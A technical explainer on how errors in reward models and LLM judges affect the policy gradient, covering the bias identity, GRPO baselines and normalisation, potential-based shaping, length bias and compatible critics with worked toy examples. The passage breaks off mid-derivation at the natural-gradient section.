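# When a Wrong Reward Model or Judge Can Still Improve a Policy

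## What an evaluator has to get right for a policy to improve

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something scores it, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In textbook problems, the environment provides the score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. Language models seldom have a signal like that. No instrument can measure whether a summary is faithful or medical advice is sound, so developers use a second model to score outputs, and that model makes mistakes.

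An evaluator's scores affect the trained model only through a weighted average, and a score can be badly wrong without changing that average. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual quality measures count every error as harmful. They prove that some errors have a negligible effect on training and that a few even speed it up. Whether an evaluator is fit to train against therefore depends on which errors it makes and on what the trained model is doing at the time.

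### Where the scores come from

The policy is the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The true reward is the score the designer wants to maximise. Designers usually know it for only a few responses that a person has carefully graded or that have been fully checked. The rest get their scores from an evaluator, which is any learned system that scores responses during training.

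A critic is an evaluator that predicts how much reward will follow an action in settings where the reward is eventually observed. Its trainers fit it to the rewards that the current policy collects, so they can always compare its predictions with the outcomes. They can't check a reward model this way, because it stands in for a reward that nobody observes. Instead, annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the reward model to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The standard loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare responses. Lambert notes that judges tend to trail dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks, though they need far less preference data.

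Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward model built from human preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two independent papers of 2011 that inferred an agent's objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Researchers wanted an alternative to handwritten rewards, which are hard to get right. Nobody has a formula for a good household robot, and agents exploit gaps in the formulas people do write, for instance by leaving a game early to avoid losing points. To build InstructGPT, which set the early recipe for RLHF, OpenAI first taught a language model to follow instructions, then trained a reward model on responses to about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. Most such recipes also penalize the policy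 for drifting from its starting point.

A judge can also grade responses against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt, by returning a yes or no on every criterion. For medical questions, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward equal to the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug and 3 for mentioning a side effect, and takes off 2 for needless alarm. A response that names the drug, omits the side effect and needlessly alarms the reader earns (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. The judge has to grade every response the policy samples, so price matters. Under the study's grading protocols, a thousand tasks cost $133.20 to grade with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with the open model Gemma 4 26B. The same concern motivates *Small Language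 Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which examines whether much smaller models could replace the proprietary or very large judges that existing systems mostly rely on.

In mathematics and programming, a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. Developers call training with these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The rewards are cleaner, but they still differ from the true reward. Shang and colleagues observe that a check on a mathematical answer usually ignores the intermediate steps and sometimes misreads the answer's format, and that no set of unit tests is complete.

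Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, is a common way to train a policy on scores from any source. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the evaluator scores each. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 1, 1, −1 and −1. These numbers estimate the advantage, which is how much better a response is than the policy's average on that prompt. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far one batch can move the policy. Older methods estimated the average with a critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO replaces the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, with the group's scores.

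### The update as an average

Behind GRPO and its relatives lies one formula. Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability of response y under a policy with parameters θ, and let r(y) be the true reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward

J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y),

summed over all responses. The rewards do not depend on θ, so the gradient of J, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, is Σ ∇π(y) r(y). By the chain rule ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting that turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses:

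g = ∇J = E[ s(y) r(y) ], with s(y) = ∇log π(y).

This is the policy gradient. Statisticians call s(y) the score function, but it is unrelated to the scores an evaluator gives. It is a vector that points in the direction the parameters should move to make response y more likely. Each sampled response moves the parameters along its own s(y), in proportion to its reward. Because the formula is an average over the policy's own responses, a trainer can estimate it by sampling some and scoring them. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) proves the general version for tasks with many steps, where the expected future reward of an action replaces r(y).

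Now put an evaluator in place of the true reward. Write its score as r(y) + e(y), where e(y) is its error on response y, and hold the evaluator fixed while the policy takes a step. The update then follows

ĝ = E[ s(y) (r(y) + e(y)) ] = g + E[ s(y) e(y) ].

So the bias of the gradient, the difference between the direction the policy takes and the one it should take, is

b = ĝ − g = E[ s(y) e(y) ].

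The bias in the policy gradient is the average product of the score function and the evaluator's error. Because this average weights each response by its probability under the policy, even a large error on a response the policy almost never writes has little effect. Errors on common responses can also cancel if their contributions to the gradient are equal and opposite. An error whose average product with the score function is zero is called an orthogonal error, and it does not change the policy gradient.

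An approximate critic's error is generally not orthogonal. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) explains that such a critic therefore biases the gradient, and the policy is no longer guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. Sutton and colleagues found a way to build and fit a critic so that its error is orthogonal, but the method severely restricts the critic's form.

Bias also differs from the noise that comes from scoring only a few responses. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) splits every gradient estimate into the true gradient, a bias, and a noise term that averages to zero. More samples reduce the noise but not the bias, so a larger batch will not correct for a systematically wrong evaluator.

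### Three standards for a right direction

The strictest standard requires ĝ to equal g. The bias is then zero, and a step on the evaluator's scores is on average the same as a step on the true reward.

A looser standard is that ĝ be a positive multiple of g. An evaluator that reports exactly half of every true reward meets it, since the update has the right direction and a larger learning rate can make up for its smaller size. When training mixes many prompts, the multiple has to be the same for all of them. Suppose one prompt's gradient raises a parameter by 1 and another's lowers it by 0.9, so the true sum is 0.1 upward. An evaluator that doubles every score on the second prompt changes the sum to 0.8 downward, even though its scores are exactly proportional to the true rewards on each prompt. GRPO itself reweights prompts in a similar way, because dividing by the standard deviation of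 each prompt's rewards gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail.

The loosest useful standard is a positive inner product, ⟨ĝ, g⟩ > 0. Geometrically, the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. Sutton and colleagues remark that this is enough to ensure improvement, and the reason takes one line. Suppose the gradient of J cannot change too abruptly: between any two settings of the parameters it changes by at most L times the distance between them. Bounded rewards and a policy with bounded second derivatives ensure this. Then a step of size η along ĝ gives

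J(θ + ηĝ) ≥ J(θ) + η⟨g, ĝ⟩ − (L/2) η² ‖ĝ‖².

The gain grows with η and the possible loss with η², so the gain is larger than the loss when the step is small enough. Every η below 2⟨g, ĝ⟩ / (L‖ĝ‖²) raises the expected true reward.

Even with the best choice of η, the improvement this bound guarantees can be small, because it is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. At 60 degrees it is a quarter of what a perfect evaluator would guarantee, and at 80 degrees it is 3 per cent.

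Nobody can measure the angle without knowing g, but a bound on the bias is sometimes available, and it can settle the matter. If the error vector b is shorter than the true gradient, the inner product must be positive, since

⟨ĝ, g⟩ = ‖g‖² + ⟨b, g⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² − ‖b‖ ‖g‖ > 0.

Ajalloeian and Stich show that when the bias b and the true gradient g satisfy ‖b‖² ≤ m‖g‖², with m below 1, each sufficiently small step still guarantees a fraction 1 − m of the progress that an unbiased gradient would. A bias half as long as the gradient leaves three quarters of the guaranteed progress, and a bias nine tenths as long leaves 19 per cent.

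A small bias in the gradient is sufficient for a policy to improve, but it isn't necessary. An evaluator that triples every true reward produces the gradient estimate ĝ = 3g, where g is the true gradient. The bias is 2g, twice as long as the true gradient, but the estimate still points in exactly the right direction. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) maps the conditions that different authors have placed on biased gradients. It proves that a bound on the length of the bias implies a bound on the inner product of the estimated and true gradients, and that the converse fails. Engineers already rely on this tolerance when they reduce communication between machines by transmitting only the few largest coordinates of a gradient, as they often do. This biases every step, but training still converges because what remains points broadly in the right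 direction.

### An example with three responses

A toy case shows how much an evaluator's accuracy and usefulness can differ. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with feature values 1, 0 and −1. The policy is a softmax with one parameter, θ, so the probability of a response is proportional to e raised to the power θ times its feature value. Raising θ shifts probability toward A and away from C. Sutton and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both analyse policies of this form, with more features. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3.

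For a softmax policy, the score function is the response's feature minus the policy's average feature. At θ = 0, the average feature is 0, so the score function is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

Only A is right: the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for the others. The true gradient is

g = (1/3)(1·1 + 0·0 + (−1)·0) = 1/3.

The evaluator gives A a score of 1, B a score of 3 and C a score of 0. It ranks a worthless response first, by a wide margin. The gradient it produces is

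ĝ = (1/3)(1·1 + 0·3 + (−1)·0) = 1/3.

The two gradients are identical because the evaluator is wrong only about B, where the score function is zero. A step that takes θ from 0 to 0.3 raises the probability of A, and with it the expected true reward, from 0.33 to about 0.44. The probability of B, which the evaluator rates highest, falls slightly.

When a policy has only one parameter, each gradient is a single number, so being a positive multiple of another gradient is the same as having a positive inner product with it.

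| Scores for A, B, C | Mean squared error | Gradient at θ = 0 | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (true reward) | 0 | 1/3 | correct |
| 1, 3, 0 | 3 | 1/3 | correct |
| 3, 0, 0 | 4/3 | 1 | right way, three times as long |
| 1, 0, 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | right way, half as long |
| 1, 0, 2 | 4/3 | −1/3 | wrong way |

The evaluator with the largest mean squared error produces exactly the right step. Two others have the same mean squared error, 4/3, but move the policy in opposite directions. Ranking accuracy, the share of test prompts on which an evaluator puts the best response on top, also fails to separate helpful evaluators from harmful ones. The scores 1, 3, 0 and the scores 1, 0, 2 both put the wrong response on top for this prompt, but only one of them makes the policy worse.

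Plesner and colleagues found something similar at full scale when they trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters against a range of judges on medical, legal and financial tasks. They measured how well each judge's verdicts matched those of three frontier models using F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 as judges. Training with Gemma produced one of the better policies, but training with Qwen3 left the policy worse than no training at all. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since a very weak judge with an F1 of 0.54 led to low policy scores. The study did not isolate which errors caused which outcome. But F1 counts all criteria equally and, as the paper notes, does not measure whether the weighted rewards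 give competing responses the right relative advantages. The bias identity likewise shows that the effect of a judge's errors depends on how they are distributed across the responses the policy is choosing between.

### Right on average, at the current policy

An evaluator's gradient is unbiased if it is right on average over the current policy's responses. The gradient from a single batch can still point the wrong way. More importantly, the bias depends on θ through both the response probabilities and the score function, so an unbiased gradient can become biased when the policy moves, even if the evaluator's errors stay the same. The match in the toy example holds because B's score function happens to be zero at θ = 0, and it ends once the policy moves.

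Improvement is guaranteed throughout a run only if the inner product stays positive at every policy along the way. This gets harder as the policy nears an optimum, because the true gradient shrinks toward zero. A bias that shrinks in proportion to the gradient does no lasting harm, but one of constant size eventually cancels it. Ajalloeian and Stich show that training then stalls at a distance from the optimum that depends on the size of the bias, and that lowering the learning rate does not reduce this distance.

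The optimiser can also do worse than stall. In one of their examples, the task is to minimise a function that rises with a constant slope of 1 to the right of its lowest region, and the reported slope is always too low by 2. From any starting point on that slope, the reported value is −1 instead of 1, so the optimiser moves away from the minimum forever, whatever the step size.

With a frozen reward model, this risk arises because the policy follows the gradient of its expected score under that model. Shang and colleagues note that with exact gradients and very small steps, this expected score can never fall during training. The true reward has no such guarantee, so a trainer would see evaluator scores rise whether the true reward was rising or falling.

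## Removing errors that are the same for every response to a prompt

In the three-response example, the evaluator's error was orthogonal at only one setting of the policy's parameter. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt is orthogonal at every setting, so it never biases the policy gradient, however large it is. This is also why GRPO can subtract a group's average score without changing the update's expected direction.

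### Why a constant error cancels

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to 1, whatever the policy's parameters are. The average of the score function over the policy's own responses is therefore

E[ s(y) ] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Suppose the evaluator's error on prompt x is c(x) for every response. It causes a bias of

b = E[ s(y) c(x) ] = c(x) E[ s(y) ] = 0.

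Sutton and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to be right about the relative values of the actions within each state, but not about their absolute level or how that level varies from state to state.

A judge that scores every answer to medical prompts two points too high, and every answer to legal prompts one point too low, produces the same expected gradient as an accurate judge. Real leniency is rarely this uniform. If a judge adds two points on a scale that stops at ten, answers worth 5 and 9 get 7 and 10, so the gap between them shrinks from four points to three. A yes-or-no judge can be lenient only towards wrong answers, because the right ones already pass. In both cases, only the part of the error that all responses share cancels from the expected gradient.

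Reward models trained on preferences have an arbitrary offset on every prompt. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the training data cannot determine the offset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating such a model's scores as absolute measurements. The model may score the worst answer to one question above the best answer to another and still be sound for training a policy.

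Removing the offset may not be sound when developers use reward models to filter data. They keep the highest-scoring responses from a pool that spans many prompts, so the offset affects which responses are kept. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the top 30 per cent by raw score gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt. Every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but the kept responses were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful. The offsets had therefore carried information about quality, even though a preference loss does not train the model to learn it. Accuracy within prompts is the relevant test for a policy gradient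 but a poor guide for filtering. In a separate experiment, the reward model that was most accurate at ranking responses within a prompt selected a worse set than one that had also learned each prompt's average rating.

### Offsets still add noise

A constant error leaves the average update alone but can make individual updates wildly variable. In the three-response example at θ = 0, where the score functions are 1, 0 and −1, a trainer who samples one response and multiplies its score by its score function gets one of three equally likely estimates of the gradient:

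| Score used | Estimate from A, B, C | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| true reward + 10 | 11, 0, −10 | 1/3 | 73.56 |
| true reward − 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.07 |
| true reward − 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.06 |

All four averages are correct, but with the offset of 10, the trainer needs 331 times as many samples to match the true reward's precision. Subtracting the policy's average reward, 1/3, from the true reward cuts the variance to a third.

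*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the baseline that minimises variance, which is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of each response's score function. The usual target is the ordinary average reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls that the variance-minimising choice, but the last row shows that this is not quite right. B has weight zero there, so the best baseline is the average of A's reward and C's, which is 1/2. The difference is small in this case, and *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) shows that the exact minimiser can make learning slower and less stable over a finite run than the ordinary average does.

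### Baselines for language models

A baseline is a quantity that the trainer subtracts from the reward and that does not depend on the sampled response. It may depend on the prompt or, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) points out, on anything else that is independent of the response once the prompt is given. (Baselines that do depend on the response need a correction term, which a later section supplies from trusted labels.)

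The older choice is a learned value. At every token, a critic predicts the final reward from the text so far. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) explains that a badly fitted critic still gives an unbiased gradient if the trainer subtracts its prediction from the full observed reward. The proof above applies at each token because each prediction uses only text that precedes the next token.

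Many implementations instead compare each prediction partly with later predictions. A prediction made after a token depends on that token, so its error does not cancel. A parameter λ sets the balance between the observed reward and the critic's later predictions. At λ = 1 the advantage uses only the observed reward, and lowering λ adds bias. A little bias can help, as it did on a collection of procedurally generated reasoning puzzles, where training with λ = 0.999888 produced higher rewards than training with λ = 1. At λ = 0.999888, about 40 per cent of the final reward's signal still reaches the first token of an 8,192-token response.

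Their main experiments kept λ at 1, so the critic's errors could add noise but not bias. The noise still affected the results. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, an ordinary critic did better than a group average on the puzzles, slightly worse on predicting program inputs and outputs, and even worse on Sudoku. When the critic could also see the solved Sudoku grid, which was hidden from the policy, it did better than the group average. The solved grid is the same whatever the policy writes, so showing it to the critic cannot bias the gradient.

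The leave-one-out average needs no critic. The policy writes G responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the other G − 1. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, this average has a standard error of 0.19 with 8 responses and 0.13 with 16. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare it with an ideal baseline, the policy's exact expected reward. The resulting gradient has a mean squared error that exceeds the ideal one by a term proportional to 1/G², while the error as a whole falls only as 1/G, so the penalty soon becomes minor. They also rewrite the gradient as an average over all pairs of responses in the group, where each pair contributes

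½ (s_i − s_j)(r_i − r_j).

Only differences between scores appear. An offset of 10 therefore cancels inside every group, not just on average, and adds no variance at all.

The method relies on independent responses. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) shows that if a sampler deliberately spreads the responses out, the average score of the others is no longer independent of the response it is compared with, and the gradient becomes biased. Scores that depend on the whole group cause a related problem. If two responses receive the same bonus for differing from each other, the bonus cancels when their scores are compared. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes this as a blindness of GRPO, because the subtraction removes shared rewards along with shared errors.

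GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response under evaluation. If b_i is the leave-one-out average for response i and μ the group mean, then μ = (r_i + (G − 1) b_i)/G, and

r_i − μ = (1 − 1/G)(r_i − b_i).

Including a response in its own baseline therefore multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, which is 0.875 for G = 8. For example, if one of eight responses gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is 1 with a leave-one-out baseline and 0.875 with the group mean as the baseline. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write GPU code over several turns, derives the same factor and uses a leave-one-out baseline to remove it.

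When all groups are the same size, a learning rate 1.14 times as large makes up for the factor at G = 8. This fits the advice in *What Broke & Why* (2026), which predicts that leave-one-out will make a run slightly cleaner but not fundamentally different. When group sizes vary, no single learning rate can make up for it, because a prompt with 2 responses keeps half its gradient and one with 16 keeps 94 per cent.

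### When the evaluator's scale varies by prompt

Subtracting a per-prompt baseline cannot correct an error of scale. If the evaluator multiplies the true reward by a positive factor a(x) that varies by prompt, each prompt's gradient keeps its direction, but the sum over prompts can change direction, as in the one-parameter example in the previous section.

Suppose two prompts have true gradients (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.1), which sum to (0.1, 0.1). If the evaluator scales the first prompt's rewards by 0.2 and leaves the second's unchanged, the sum becomes (−0.7, 0.1). The inner product of the two sums is −0.06, so a small step along the evaluator's gradient lowers the true reward.

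A much smaller distortion would be enough to reverse the update. The inner products of the two gradients with the true sum are 0.1 and −0.08, so this happens when the first factor is less than 0.8 times the second. Positive factors can reverse the update only if at least one prompt's own gradient has a negative inner product with the true sum.

Preference training can easily produce unequal factors. In a well-fitted reward model, the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one. If 95 per cent of annotators agree on a factual question, the gap is 2.9. If 70 per cent agree on a matter of style, it is 0.85. These gaps measure how much annotators agree, which may differ from how much the designer cares about each prompt. Random mistakes in right-or-wrong verdicts also rescale each prompt's gradient, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri,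 Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows for mistake rates that vary by prompt.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's second operation, dividing by the group's standard deviation, removes a scale factor. If an evaluator reports a(x) r(y) + c(x), subtracting the group mean removes c(x), and the division removes a(x), which is in both the numerator and the denominator. The division also removes the factor 1 − 1/G, so standardised leave-one-out advantages are exactly GRPO's, as *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves.

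The drawback is that dividing by the standard deviation reweights prompts even when the evaluator is perfect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the weights for right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so in large groups the division multiplies the prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. The updates then follow the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate, a result they credit to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025). Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but before that point a step that raises one can lower the other. In the two-prompt example, if the policy solves the first prompt half the time and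 the second 5 per cent of the time, the weights of 2 and 4.6 make the combined step lower the average success rate.

Bay and Yearick examined the effect of the division using the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B solves 215,608 mathematics problems. In the large-group limit, the division raises the share of the gradient that comes from problems with solve rates below 10 or above 90 per cent from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. With groups of 8, the share rises only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent in a simulated run, because many groups on such problems are all right or all wrong and produce no update. The extra weight can help. In the same simulation, the policy ended up solving the hardest quarter of prompts 99 per cent of the time with the division and 88 per cent without it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so updates for different prompts could not conflict the way they do in a language model.

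*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference in a small test on a real model, which had 1 billion parameters and was trained for 80 steps on school mathematics. Dropping both the division and GRPO's normalisation by response length changed accuracy from 0.526 to 0.529 with one random seed and to 0.544 with another. These changes are about as large as the spread between seeds. Eighty steps are too few to show the long-run effects of the two objectives.

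Some trainers discard groups whose rewards are all equal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that in the remaining groups, correct responses get too small an advantage on hard prompts and too large a one on easy prompts. The discarded groups contributed nothing to the gradient, though, so discarding them doesn't change the direction of a prompt's expected gradient. It only increases the gradient's size, by a factor of one over the probability of a mixed group, meaning one whose rewards are not all equal. With G = 8, the gradient becomes about 3 times as large for a prompt solved 5 per cent of the time. Hard prompts gain this extra weight if the trainer resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. If the trainer draws a new prompt instead, hard prompts enter the batch less often by the same factor, so the balance between hard and easy prompts doesn't change.

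With graded scores, the division can do more than reweight prompts. In a group of two, it keeps only the sign of the difference, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5. The policy then learns to win comparisons by any margin, and it may give up rare excellent responses for common ones that are slightly better than average. Larger groups reduce this effect, but when the evaluator's scores for a prompt barely differ, that prompt still gets a full-sized update, even if the differences are only noise.

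### Scores for intermediate steps

Some evaluators score a response while the policy is still writing it, for instance after each step of a proof. Adding such scores to the reward generally changes what the policy is trying to achieve. Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, adds them in a form that cancels. It takes any function Φ of the text so far, called a potential, and gives each step an extra reward of

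F = γ Φ(h′) − Φ(h),

where h is the text before the step, h′ the text after it, and γ the discount, a factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

With γ = 1, suppose the potential is 0.4 at the prompt, 0.9 after one step, 0.1 after two, and 0 once the response is complete. The extra rewards are 0.5, −0.8 and −0.1, which sum to −0.4. A second response with potentials 0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 0 gets −0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, which also sum to −0.4. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the prompt's potential remains, and it is the same for all responses. From any later point h, the remaining extra rewards sum to −Φ(h), which is fixed before the policy chooses its next step. Shaping is therefore another form of baseline. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds whether or not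 the potential is a good guide to progress.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two conditions for language-model agents. The potential must be zero at the end, and the shaping must use the same discount as the reward. If either condition fails, the evaluator's errors no longer cancel. Had the two responses above kept their last potentials of 0.1 and 0.7 at the end, the second would have gained 0.6 on the first only because the evaluator scored it higher. If the shaping uses γ = 0.9 while the reward is undiscounted, each intermediate state adds −0.1 Φ(h) to the total reward. With potentials around 0.5, every additional step then lowers the total reward by about 0.05, and the policy learns to stop early.

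Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof that it may, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends freezing it because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential changes along with the policy. For a policy gradient, the trainer only needs to hold the potential fixed while scoring each batch. The sum then cancels within every response, and the trainer can update the potential before the next batch.

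Ordinary bonuses lack this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, notes that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or delay their end. Even a bonus given once for reaching a milestone can change which attempts the policy prefers.

### Why a bias towards length does not cancel

A judge that prefers long answers makes an error that varies between responses to the same prompt. Suppose it adds β points per token, so that e(y) = β L(y), where L(y) is the length of the response. The bias is

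b = β E[ s(y) L(y) ] = β ∇E[ L(y) ].

This is β times the gradient of the policy's expected length, so training favors longer answers as well as better ones. A baseline removes only the error due to the average answer length for the prompt. If all answers to a prompt are equally long, that removes the whole error, but if their lengths differ, the longer answers are still overrated relative to the shorter ones.

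For example, suppose a correct answer has 200 tokens and a true reward of 1, and a wrong answer has 1,200 tokens and a true reward of 0. A judge that adds 0.1 per hundred tokens to the true reward scores both at 1.2, so the pair provides no training signal. If the judge adds 0.15 per hundred tokens, the correct answer scores 1.3 and the wrong one 1.8, so the update favours the wrong answer. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change this gap of 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation changes its size but still leaves the wrong answer with the higher score.

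Deliberate length penalties change the objective in the same way, but in the opposite direction. *Length Value Model* reports results for a 30-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and a length penalty. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, average response length fell from 6,595 to 5,599 tokens, and accuracy fell from 60 to 51 per cent.

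## Fitting an evaluator whose errors cancel in the policy gradient

Unlike a length bias, some errors that differ between responses to the same prompt do no harm. A trainer who can observe the true reward on the policy's own responses can fit an evaluator that is wrong about every one of those responses and still gives the exact policy gradient. Sutton and colleagues proved this for critics, and Konda and Tsitsiklis independently arrived at the same idea in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*.

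The result is about evaluators that score actions or whole responses. It isn't needed for a critic that only supplies a baseline, because that critic's predictions don't depend on the response.

### The theorem and its proof

Let f_w(y) be the evaluator's score for response y, where w is the list of weights the trainer can adjust. The theorem requires compatibility and a least-squares fit.

Compatibility means that the evaluator's gradient with respect to its own weights is the policy's score function:

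∇_w f_w(y) = s(y).

The simplest evaluator with this property is f_w(y) = wᵀs(y), a weighted sum of the entries of the score function. It has one weight for each policy parameter.

The fit must minimise the mean squared error E[(r(y) − f_w(y))²] over responses drawn from the current policy, or at least reach a point where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

E[ (r(y) − f_w(y)) ∇_w f_w(y) ] = 0.

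To prove the theorem, start from this equation and use compatibility to replace ∇_w f_w(y) with s(y):

E[ (r(y) − f_w(y)) s(y) ] = 0.

The evaluator's error is therefore orthogonal. Splitting the average in two gives

E[ s(y) r(y) ] − E[ s(y) f_w(y) ] = 0.

The left-hand term is the true gradient g, so

E[ s(y) f_w(y) ] = g.

The evaluator's scores thus produce the exact gradient. The proof never uses the size of the error, which can be large.

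With many prompts, the averages are also taken over prompts, and in a task with many steps, they weight each state by how often the policy visits it. The trainer observes the rewards of individual attempts rather than their expected value, but can still use those rewards as regression targets because their noise averages out.

Sutton and colleagues pass on a remark by Tsitsiklis that an evaluator linear in the score function may be the only kind that is compatible. Integrating the condition leaves a little more room. If ∇_w f_w(y) = s(y) for every w, then

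f_w(y) = h(y) + wᵀs(y),

where h is any function that does not depend on w. A trainer could take an existing evaluator h, however biased, and fit w to the differences r(y) − h(y). The proof applies unchanged.

For a softmax policy with features φ(y), the compatible evaluator is

f_w(y) = wᵀ( φ(y) − E[φ(y)] ).

The evaluator uses the same features as the policy, shifted so that they average to zero on every prompt. Its scores then also average to zero, whatever the weights, so Sutton and colleagues suggest thinking of it as an estimate of the advantage, not of the reward.

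### The gradient as a projection

Konda and Tsitsiklis explain the result geometrically. Treat any function of the response as a vector with one entry per response, and define the inner product of two functions as the policy's average of their product. Each entry of the policy gradient is then the inner product of the reward with one entry of the score function:

g_i = E[ s_i(y) r(y) ].

The span of the functions s_i is the set of their weighted sums. Any reward splits into a part inside the span and a remainder orthogonal to every s_i. The remainder adds nothing to any g_i, so the gradient depends only on the part inside the span. That part is the projection of the reward onto the span, which least squares computes. For a policy with ten parameters, at most ten numbers specify this projection, even if the full reward covers a million responses and takes a million numbers to describe.

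Strict compatibility is also a stronger condition than the geometry requires. Konda and Tsitsiklis require only that the span of the critic's features contain the span of the score function. After a least-squares fit, the critic's error is orthogonal to all of its features, and therefore to every s_i. They give two reasons for adding features. First, when some entries of the score function are close to zero or nearly duplicate each other, a fit that uses only the score function's entries as features becomes unstable. Second, a critic trained partly on its own later predictions (λ below 1) can only approximate the projection, and a richer set of features can reduce the approximation error.

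In the three-response example at θ = 0, the score function for A, B and C is (1, 0, −1) and the true reward is (1, 0, 0). The policy has one parameter, so the compatible evaluator has one weight:

w = E[s r] / E[s²] = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

Its scores are (0.5, 0, −0.5). The true advantages are the rewards minus their average of 1/3, or (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The evaluator is wrong about all three responses. It scores A and C too low by 1/6 and B too high by 1/3, and it puts B well above C although both are worthless. The gradient is nevertheless

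ĝ = (1/3)(1·0.5 + 0·0 + (−1)·(−0.5)) = 1/3.

The errors on A and C are equal and their score functions are opposite, so the two contributions cancel. The error on B again has no effect.

Now suppose B is the best response, with a true reward of 3. The true gradient at θ = 0 is still 1/3, and least squares gives the same scores as before. But as θ rises, the true gradient shrinks, reaching zero at θ = 0.60, where the expected reward peaks at 1.43. A trainer who refits the evaluator after every step will stop there. If the trainer keeps the original scores instead, θ keeps rising until the policy almost always outputs A, and the expected reward falls towards 1, below its starting value of 1.33.

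The convergence proof of Sutton and colleagues assumes that the evaluator is fully refit for each new policy. If the step sizes also shrink to zero slowly enough, the true gradient converges to zero. Konda and Tsitsiklis instead use an evaluator, or critic, that learns continuously and faster than the policy, so that it can keep up.

### The fitted weights are the natural gradient

Putting f_w(y) = wᵀs(y) into the fit equation and moving one term to the other side gives

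E[ s(y) s(y)ᵀ ] w = E[ s(y) r(y) ] = g.

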